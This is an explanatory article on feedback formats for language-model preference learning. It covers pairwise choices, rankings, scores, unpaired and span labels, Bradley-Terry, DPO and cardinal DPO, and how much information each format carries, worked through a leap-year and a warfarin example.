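# Feedback formats for preference learning: pairwise, ranked, unpaired and fine-grained labels

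## What a feedback label is and how it changes a model

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that uses judgements of a model's responses to change how the model writes. A person or another AI system reads the responses and records a judgement, such as that one answer is better than another, that an answer deserves four out of five, or that a sentence is false. The recorded judgement is a feedback label, and its form is the feedback format.

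Developers rely on such labels where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with a poem or a tactful reply. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists preference training alongside two other kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on web text: imitation of example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Judgements have a practical advantage over example answers, because both people and AI models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Judgements also show the model what to avoid, which example answers do not.

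### Prompt, response, policy, reference model, reward model

A user sends a prompt, written $x$, and the model returns a response, written $y$. A language model produces the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A label changes a model by moving probability towards some responses and away from others.

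Two more models appear in most of what follows. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy taken when preference training starts, and training discourages the policy from drifting far from it. The reward model, $r_\phi(x, y)$, has its own parameters $\phi$ and scores a response's quality with a single number. Developers usually build it from the same language model, add a small final layer that outputs the score, and then train it on the labels.

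### One prompt, four responses, six formats

Suppose a user asks, "Why do we have leap years?" and the policy produces four responses. Each has a true reward, meaning the quality that labels are supposed to uncover. In practice nobody can observe this reward, but we assume its values here.

| Response | Text | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Earth takes about 365.24 days to circle the Sun, and the calendar year has 365. An extra day about every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons. | 2 |
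| B | Because the Earth's orbit takes slightly longer than 365 days. | 1 |
| C | A year really lasts about 365.24 days, so nearly every fourth year gets an extra day. The Romans put it at the end of December. | 0.5 |
| D | The Moon slows the Earth down, so we need more days. Anyone could look that up. | −1 |

B is correct but doesn't explain what the extra day does. C explains more but gets a fact wrong, since the Romans put the day in February. D is wrong and rude. A careful annotator would record the following.

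| Format | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Of A and B, A is better |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C, then D |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, C 3, D 1 |
| Unpaired labels (good if the true reward is above zero) | A good, B good, C good, D bad |
| Aspect labels (correct / complete / polite) | A yes, yes, yes; B yes, no, yes; C no, yes, yes; D no, no, no |
| Span labels | C: second sentence marked false. D: first sentence marked false, second marked rude. A and B: no marks |

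Every row loses some information. The pairwise choice and the ranking are ordinal feedback, which gives the order but not the distances. Scores are meant to be cardinal feedback, with numbers that measure quality, but the gap of 1 between A and B and the gap of 0.5 between B and C are both recorded as one point. The unpaired labels put A and C in the same class. B and C each pass two of the three aspects, so the aspect labels don't determine their order until somebody decides how much weight to give correctness relative to completeness.

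Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, sort feedback formats into those that describe relations between several responses and those that describe properties of a single response. They say relations come naturally to annotators but hold less information, while properties hold more and take more effort to collect. This is a reasonable first guide, but it fits the unpaired label badly, because a good-or-bad mark describes a single response yet has only two possible values.

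### Where the formats came from, and who does the labelling

Psychologists and statisticians worked out the main formats long before anyone trained a language model. In 1927 Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described how to measure psychological values from comparisons. He meant the method to cover both physical stimuli and things with no physical unit, such as the excellence of specimens on an educational scale or opinions on disputed public issues. In 1932 Rensis Likert introduced the graded rating scale now named after him. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model of paired comparisons that most preference training now assumes, although Ernst Zermelo had described the same idea in 1929 for ranking chess players.

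Machine learning researchers adopted numerical scores first. In the 2000s, several groups had people give an artificial agent numerical rewards for its actions, and a system called TAMER trained a model to predict those rewards. Pairwise feedback became prominent in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of agents playing Atari games and trained a reward predictor on their choices. OpenAI began applying the method to text in 2019. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

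A language model can also do the labelling. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model reads a written principle and two responses and picks the one that fits the principle better. AI labels are appealing largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but biased, for instance towards responses that resemble the judge's own. Where a problem has a known answer, a program can produce the label without a judge by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. The label format and the training losses are the same for all these sources.

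### From rewards to choices: the Bradley-Terry model

To learn rewards from choices, a training method needs an assumption about how one produces the other. The Bradley-Terry model supplies it:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$, and $r(x, y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to that prompt. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal rewards, the probability is one half.

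For the leap-year responses, a labeller prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. So more than a quarter of the labels on A and B will favour B, even if every labeller does the job properly. A labeller prefers A to D 95% of the time, but B to C only 62% of the time.

The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding 1.5 to all four rewards would leave each of these percentages unchanged, but it would raise D's reward to 0.5 and move D from bad to good. Pairwise choices therefore cannot determine the zero point, which unpaired labels depend on.

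The model is an assumption about real judgements. Lambert calls it a useful approximation but notes that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that their preferences can shift over a long labelling session and depend on how the screen presents the options. For rankings, researchers use an extension called the Plackett-Luce model, in which the labeller repeatedly chooses the best remaining response.

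### The first route: a reward model and reinforcement learning

The older route from labels to policy has two steps. First, developers fit the reward model to the comparisons by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of labelled comparisons, $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred (the winner), $y_l is the other one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The bracketed quantity is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the labeller's choice. A reward model that scores A and B equally has a loss of 0.69 whichever response the label favours. A reward model that gives both their true rewards has a loss of 0.31 when the label favours A and 1.31 when it favours B. Since the label favours A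 73% of the time, the average loss is 0.58, and no other reward gap gives a lower average.

In the second step the policy writes fresh responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The objective includes a penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

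In this formula, only the prompts come from $\mathcal{D}$; the policy generates the responses, written $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of the log-ratio $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as their distributions move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

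The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

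The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and $Z(x)$ scales the results so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Suppose A, B, C and D were the only possible responses and the reference model gave each of them 25%. With $\beta = 1$ and the true rewards, the best policy gives A 61%, B 22%, C 14% and D 3%, at a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference model. Halving $\beta$ raises A to 84%, cuts D to 0.2% and increases the divergence to 0.85.

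### The second route: direct losses

For real responses $Z(x)$ is far too costly to compute, because it sums over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. They solved the last formula for the reward. With $h^*(x,y)$ standing for the log-ratio of a response under the best policy, the result is:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(h^*(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only their difference. Subtract one reward from the other and the term disappears. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, direct preference optimisation or DPO:

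$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the log-ratio of a response under the current policy. The formula is the reward-model loss with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the reward. It has no separate reward model and no explicit KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint now enters through the reference model inside the loss.

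The leap-year example illustrates the substitution. Under the best policy for $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 0.89 for A and −0.11 for B. Both are below the true reward by 1.11, which is $\log Z(x)$, so their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. An update on the label "A is better than B" then raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. The weight on this update depends on how wrong the policy's implied ordering is. It starts at half its maximum, shrinks as A's log-ratio rises above B's and grows if A's falls below B's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Other direct losses suit other labels. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky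 optimisation), for example, trains the policy on single responses marked desirable or undesirable.

### What separates the two routes

DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and developers can compute the reference probabilities once, before training. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward model and often a fourth network that estimates future reward, and it requires generating text throughout training. In the original 2023 experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement-learning method on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert reports that several later studies, some with the data held constant, found that reinforcement learning did slightly better. One likely reason is that DPO trains on responses written by an earlier version of the model or by a different model, whereas reinforcement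 learning trains on what the policy writes now. He still recommends that most practitioners begin with direct losses on AI-labelled pairs, and considers the choice of data much more important than the choice of algorithm.

With a reward model, the label format matters only while that model is being trained. The reinforcement-learning step then uses the model's numerical output in the same way whether the model learned from rankings, scores or marked sentences, and it applies to responses that no annotator saw. A direct loss trains the policy on the labelled responses themselves, and each format needs a loss that fits it. A team that has only good-or-bad labels on single responses cannot use them in DPO as they stand, but it can train a reward model on them as an ordinary classifier or use a loss such as KTO.

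## Deciding what the labels must be able to reveal

Collecting more labels averages out random error, but it cannot recover information that the format doesn't record. If two different sets of rewards would lead annotators to give the same labels, no number of labels will show which set is true. Whether that matters depends on how the developer plans to use the rewards.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this into a test. Labels are sufficient for an intended use if every set of rewards that fits an unlimited supply of them leads to the same result in that use, such as the same best policy. If two of these sets lead to different results, collecting more labels won't help. For the formats in the leap-year example, unlimited labels would leave the following open.

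| Format | What unlimited labels establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices or rankings, no noise | The order of the responses to each prompt | All distances, and how good any response is |
| Pairwise choices with Bradley-Terry noise, many per pair | Every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt | One constant for each prompt |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | Each response's level, to the nearest point | Whether the steps are equally large, and whether a 4 means the same on every prompt |
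| Good-or-bad marks, no noise | Which responses are above the threshold | The order and the distances on either side of it |
| Aspect labels | Which qualities each response has | How much each quality counts |
| Span labels | Where the faults are | How serious each fault is |

### Constants are harmless, multipliers are not

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant that can be added to all of that prompt's rewards. A developer who has only these comparisons therefore can't tell whether the model should have declined to answer, or whether it does worse on medicine than on astronomy. The comparisons can still train a policy, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies every response's weight in the best-policy formula by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ cancels.

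Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. With Bradley-Terry noise, such comparisons would leave one unknown constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt. The paper's experiments used reward models as annotators, so it remains open whether people can reliably compare an explanation of leap years with an answer to a different question.

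The size of the differences matters more. Suppose a user also asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" Response E warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and response F calls it safe. Training could produce either policy 1, which gives A and F, or policy 2, which gives B and E. Annotators prefer A to B and E to F, so each policy gives the preferred response to one of the two questions. With a gap of 1 between A and B, a developer should choose policy 2 if the gap between E and F is 10, because it is better by 9, but policy 1 if that gap is 0.5, because it is better by 0.5. Noiseless comparisons are identical in both cases, so they can't show which policy to choose.

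Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem concerns any algorithm that learns only which of two responses to a prompt is better, and must then pick a policy from a feasible set, meaning the policies that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the reference model. No such algorithm picks the developer's favourite for every feasible set and every possible preference. The proof takes four steps:

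1. Take two feasible policies that differ on only two prompts, with policy 1 better on one prompt and policy 2 better on the other.
2. Take two possible developers who agree about the responses to every single prompt but weigh the prompts differently, so that one prefers policy 1 overall and the other prefers policy 2.
3. Both developers would produce the same labels, so the algorithm returns the same policy for both.
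4. That policy is the wrong one for one of them.

The algorithm would still fail if the labels recorded choices between gambles, such as an even chance of A or D against B for certain. These choices reveal relative distances, but the two developers in the proof can agree about every gamble within a prompt and still weigh the prompts differently.

Whitfill and Slocum also worked out exactly how much may stay unknown. Assume that the developer's preferences between policies are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, which are the standard axioms of decision theory. Then two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ rank all policies in the same way if and only if

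$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

The constant $b(x)$ may differ between prompts, but the multiplier $a$ must be the same for all of them, and noiseless comparisons do not ensure that it is.

The theorem matters only if the model faces trade-offs. If some feasible policy gave the best response to every prompt, the order of the responses would be enough to find it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues instead that a reward model needs to get only the order right, which is correct for some uses. For example, generating several responses to a prompt and returning the one with the highest score involves no trade-offs between prompts. Training a policy does involve them, because one set of parameters serves every prompt and the KL penalty discourages every change. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation pairs through a DPO run, the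 average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those pairs may have had wrong labels, so not all of the increases necessarily reflect trade-offs.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, asked how bad the outcome can be. They describe a pretrained model as a collection of answering strategies, and post-training as learning which strategy to use on which question, when the model can't tell all the questions apart. Their smallest example has three questions and three strategies. In numbers that fit it, a direct strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the questions, a careful one 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and a third 0, 0 and 1. If the model has to use one strategy throughout, the careful one is best, with a total of 2.6 against 2 and 1, though it comes first on no question. Earlier work had shown that standard reward-model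 training on comparisons is equivalent to giving a strategy two points for each first place and one for each second. Under that system, the direct strategy beats the careful one by 4 to 3.

Zhao and colleagues proved that such a bad case exists for every pretrained model and every training algorithm, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons. In that case, the best attainable policy is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This worst-case result doesn't show how often training goes wrong, but they offer the habit of going back to check one's reasoning as a plausible instance. On 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Each choice is defensible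 because both answers were correct, but together the choices would train the model out of a habit that helps on harder questions.

### Can choice frequencies supply the missing strength?

The proof assumes that a label gives only the direction of a preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rate at which annotators disagree also reflects the preference's strength. Annotators would choose E over F 62% of the time if the gap were 0.5 and 99.995% of the time if it were 10, so their choices would distinguish the two developers. Noisy choices then reveal more than noiseless ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on having many labels for each pair.

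Real datasets typically have one label per pair, but a reward model can still estimate how often one kind of answer is preferred, because it pools similar pairs. This weakens Whitfill and Slocum's objection that nobody can read a frequency off a single label. If a thousand different pairs each contain one answer with a wrong date, the share of labels that favor the other answer can stand in for a frequency. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that a neural reward model converges to the true reward differences in this way if the noise follows Bradley-Terry, the reward is smooth enough, and there are enough comparisons.

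The noise itself is harder to defend. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let its scale $q(x)$ differ between prompts:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

A gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 and a gap of 10 with a noise scale of 10 both give 73%. Frequencies determine only the ratio of gap to noise, so the multiplier is unknown again. Annotators without medical training could easily hesitate over the warfarin question and feel certain about a misspelling, and a reward model trained on their choices would treat the misspelling as the worse fault. Ratings of how strongly annotators prefer a response can separate the gap from the noise, but only if the ratings are in known reward units and the prompt has at least two suitable comparisons. Most prompts in Khorasani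 and colleagues' training data had only one.

Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two response pairs, one differing by an obvious spelling error and the other by dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both. Even if Bradley-Terry held exactly, the difference between the two rates would be too small to measure on any budget. With a reward gap of 5, about one label in 150 would favor the worse response, and with a gap of 10, about one in 22,000.

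The shape of the noise curve matters too. Zhao and colleagues studied a version of Bradley-Terry without the exponentials, where the chance of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. Multiplying all the utilities for one prompt by ten then doesn't change how often each response is chosen, and they proved that training can again go badly wrong.

Pooling annotators causes another failure. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many Bradley-Terry choices from one person would recover that person's utilities up to a constant, but that choices from a mixture of people may not. If three users in ten prefer A to B by 10 and the other seven prefer B to A by 1, A is ahead by 2.3 on average, but only 49% of the pooled labels favour it. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), average utility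 can't be recovered if each user gives a single comparison, but repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task give some information about how strong that user's preferences are.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false, training returns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The learned strengths therefore depend partly on which pairs the team happened to compare. They also found that the strengths may mislead even when the model fits perfectly. If a team draws every winner from one generator and every loser from another, independently for each prompt, the learned reward for a response is the logarithm of how much likelier the first generator is to write it than the second.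 This reward measures how well the response distinguishes the two generators. A harmless turn of phrase that only the second generator uses could lower the reward more than a dangerous error that both make.

How quickly annotators choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are. In drift-diffusion models of decision-making, evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) shows that for linear rewards, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are added. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often correlate with the utility differences that models learn from choices. But using response times replaces an assumption about noise with one about timing, and long texts take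 longer to read however clear the choice is.

### Willingness-to-pay labels and cardinal DPO

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators to state the strength of each preference in money. The annotator ranks the better response first and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one, an amount economists call willingness to pay. As long as a dollar is worth the same to the annotator throughout, a $5 preference is five times as strong as a $1 preference, even on a different prompt. Ratings on a five-point scale can't be compared this way. To put different annotators on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation.

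A payment is still a difference between two responses to one prompt, so it leaves the prompt's constant open. It does fix the multiplier, which is what the choice between policies requires. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if payments cover every prompt and every pair of responses, a reward model fitted to them by squared error leads to the most preferred feasible policy. Their direct version, cardinal DPO, uses the same log-ratios as DPO:

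$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l,\,v)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big) - v\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the payment. DPO keeps widening the gap between the two log-ratios with diminishing force, whereas cardinal DPO stops when $\beta$ times the gap equals the payment and narrows the gap if it overshoots. At the beginning of training, DPO weights every pair equally, while cardinal DPO weights each pair in proportion to its payment. In one pair from the paper's data, the rejected answer to a question about data structures was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the annotator valued the proper answer at 6.34. In another, both answers explained "nuclear family" adequately, and the annotator valued the more formal one at an extra 0.13. Cardinal DPO therefore initially gives the data-structures pair about 49 times as much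 weight.

Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 such judgements on prompts and responses from an Anthropic dialogue dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Annotators reported that entering a payment made each item take 6–10% longer. That would be very little extra time for the added information, but the estimate is based on their impressions, not a timed trial.

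Two of the checks on the data support weaker conclusions than Whitfill and Slocum draw from them. They found that the payments cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution and count this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise around the true gap for each pair, and payments pooled across pairs with different true gaps need not look logistic. They also found that cardinal DPO predicts held-out payments with 56% less squared error than DPO. Cardinal DPO is trained to minimise squared error on payments, so it would have an advantage even if the payments added little information to the choices.

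### What the experiments found

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment with real annotators and no language-model training. Whitfill and Slocum compared pairs of models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for an annotator to say which model was better overall. The annotators also gave choices and payments for each prompt, and each method used these to set one number, the share of each model in a mixture. Cardinal DPO gave the larger share to the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. These results support the theory, but they also show that counting wins, as DPO does, gave the right answer in most cases. They may somewhat overstate cardinal DPO's advantage, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several ways of collecting the labels and expanded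 the one that looked promising.

Their simulated experiment shows a much larger effect. A reward model labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset of responses. Mistral-7B was then trained with Cardinal DPO, which used the exact reward gap for each pair, and separately with DPO, which used only the gap's sign. Cardinal DPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. These labels contain no noise, and a reward model also graded the results, so the experiment shows how much perfect knowledge of preference strength would help. Because human payments are noisy, it doesn't justify Whitfill and Slocum's inference that payments would be better to buy even if a team could afford only a tenth as many.

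With the human payments from CardinalPrefs and the same training procedure, the gains were smaller.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response that annotators preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the responses differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where they differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

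As the theory predicts, cardinal DPO gets no more pairs right overall, but it does better on the pairs that matter more and worse on some of the stylistic ones. The evidence is thin, though. Both methods are close to chance on unweighted pairs, the Arena-Hard difference is 2.1 percentage points with no error estimate, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on $\beta$. On the payment-weighted measure, cardinal DPO led by 28 points with $\beta = 0.01$ but by only 5 points with $\beta = 0.25$, where both methods fell below 30%.

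The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments don't differ greatly, but that research concerned other goods. Five annotators supplied all the labels, with one annotator per training item. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. A payment also can't reflect a fault that the annotator misses. For example, someone who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin will pay little for the warning.

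An AI judge would be a cheaper source of payments, but the amounts may be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied numerical judgements of this kind from six language models, about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. They didn't test payments for better responses, so a team that wants to use AI payments should first check whether the amounts add up. For example, the payment for A over C should equal the payment for A over B plus the payment for B over C.

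### Checking a planned format against the trade-offs

A team can apply the identification test on paper before it pays for any labels.

1. List pairs of policies that training could plausibly produce, each better than the other at something. One might give safer medical advice and the other livelier explanations, or one might refuse fewer harmless requests and the other answer fewer harmful ones.
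2. For each pair, write down two sets of rewards that colleagues might defend and that favour opposite policies.
3. Work out which labels each set of rewards would produce in the planned format. If the labels are the same, the format cannot settle that trade-off, and the training method will settle it arbitrarily.
4. If the labels differ only in how often annotators disagree, check that disagreement tracks importance. Several annotators can label a few dozen pairs whose stakes an expert already knows, including both misspellings and dangerous advice. If the two kinds of pair produce similar frequencies, the reward model won't learn the difference from choices alone.
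5. Where the format fails, add the cheapest information that would settle the matter.

For the leap-year and warfarin prompts, pairwise choices without informative noise fail at step 3. With good-or-bad marks, A, B and E would pass and only F would fail, which points to policy 2. But the marks would be the same if F's fault were trivial and just large enough to put it below the threshold.

The extra information need not take much effort to collect. The developer can decide that medical prompts count ten times as much and weight the loss accordingly. Where success is close to all-or-nothing, Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to call a tie unless one response is much better. They also cite a result from voting theory that a small number of cardinal judgements keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of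 strategies. Flags on especially bad responses could serve as cardinal judgements.

Annotators can also compare improvements on different prompts, such as whether they would rather have A instead of B on the leap-year question or E instead of F on the warfarin question. The answer is ordinal, but it bears directly on the trade-off because the impossibility theorem covers only comparisons within a single prompt. In their 401 cases, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators a question of this kind, which of two whole models they preferred, and used the answers as the yardstick.

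## Measuring information per label and per minute

The identification test assumes unlimited labels, so a format can pass it and still be poor value for money. A team with a fixed budget also needs to know how much each label narrows the range of possible rewards and how long an annotator takes to give it.

### Possible answers set only a ceiling

As a first estimate, a label with $k$ possible answers can hold at most $\log_2 k$ bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The limit is 1 bit for a pairwise choice or a good-or-bad mark, 2.3 bits for a score from 1 to 5, and 4.6 bits for a ranking of four responses, which has 24 possible orders.

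Noise reduces the information in a label well below this capacity. Suppose a developer knows that the rewards of A and B differ by 1 but has no idea which response is better, so the developer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label favours the better response 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty. The label has therefore provided 0.16 bits, about a sixth of the most it could provide. Noise also limits finer scales. A score from 0 to 100 could hold 6.7 bits, but if an annotator would score the same response 60 on Monday and 75 on Tuesday, most of the distinctions on that scale are noise.

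### Fisher information of a comparison

Fisher information takes the noise into account. Write $\delta$ for the reward gap between two responses. The Fisher information in one label about $\delta$ is

$$I(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d}{d\delta}\log P(\text{label}\mid\delta)\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative measures how fast the label's probability changes with the gap. If the probability hardly changes, the label provides little information about the gap. With $n$ independent labels, the variance of the best estimate approaches $1/(nI)$ as $n$ grows.

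For a comparison, the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(\delta)$, and the slope of the logistic function is $p(1-p)$. If the first response wins, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$. If it loses, the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$. Squaring these and weighting each by its probability gives

$$I(\delta) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

| Pair | Reward gap | $p$ | Information per label | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
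|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal responses | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 64 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 68 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 81 |
| A and D | 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 354 |

A comparison of A and D carries less than a quarter of the information in a comparison of A and B. Near-unanimous choices reveal little about the size of the gap, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the misspelling and the dangerous advice. But they establish the order quickly, since a single label is right 95% of the time. The low figure is therefore not a reason to avoid such pairs if a team needs only the order.

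Few teams collect 64 labels on one pair, but the formula also applies when a reward model pools similar pairs. The second derivative of the reward-model loss with respect to the gap is also $p(1-p)$, so this quantity determines how strongly each pair constrains the model's estimates.

Each comparison gives little information, so in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on teaching robots, Bıyık (2022) has the robot choose the questions from which it expects to learn most. A labelling team can do the same by favouring pairs that its current reward model scores about equally. Annotators take longer on close pairs, which offsets part of the gain. But a near-equal pair would give less information per minute about the size of its gap than A against D only if it took more than 5.5 times as long.

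### Unpaired labels and the number of responses read

An annotator giving an unpaired label compares one response with a threshold $t$. Suppose the developer knows $t$, and the noise is logistic with the same spread as in a pairwise comparison. The annotator then marks a response with reward $r$ as good with probability $q = \sigma(r - t)$, and the same derivation gives $q(1-q)$ as the information about $r$.

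To get the gap between two responses from these marks, the developer estimates each reward and subtracts. The variances add, so $n$ marks on each response give

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2) \approx \frac{1}{n\,q_1(1-q_1)} + \frac{1}{n\,q_2(1-q_2)}.$$

If both responses are near the threshold, one mark on each gives a variance of 8, while one comparison gives a variance of 4. Two marks on each response, four in all, therefore match one comparison. (These variances describe each label's contribution to a large sample, since nobody can estimate a gap well from one label.)

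The annotator reads two responses to make the comparison. The four marks take four readings, because a second mark of the same response by the same person would mostly repeat the first. On these assumptions, a comparison of near-equal responses gives twice as much information about the gap between them per response read. It also saves reading time because the comparison requires one reading of the prompt, while the marks require up to four.

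The advantage shrinks, and can reverse, when the responses lie on opposite sides of the threshold. With the threshold at zero, the running example gives these figures:

| Pair | Information about the gap from one comparison | From one mark on each response | Marks that match one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal responses at the threshold | 0.250 | 0.125 | 4 |
| A and B, both good | 0.197 | 0.068 | 5.7 |
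| A and D, one good and one bad | 0.045 | 0.068 | 1.3 |

For A and D, two marks give the developer more information about the gap than one comparison does, for the same amount of reading. The marks also show the absolute level, which comparisons within a prompt cannot. If 88% of annotators call A good, the developer knows that A is well above the threshold, regardless of the other responses.

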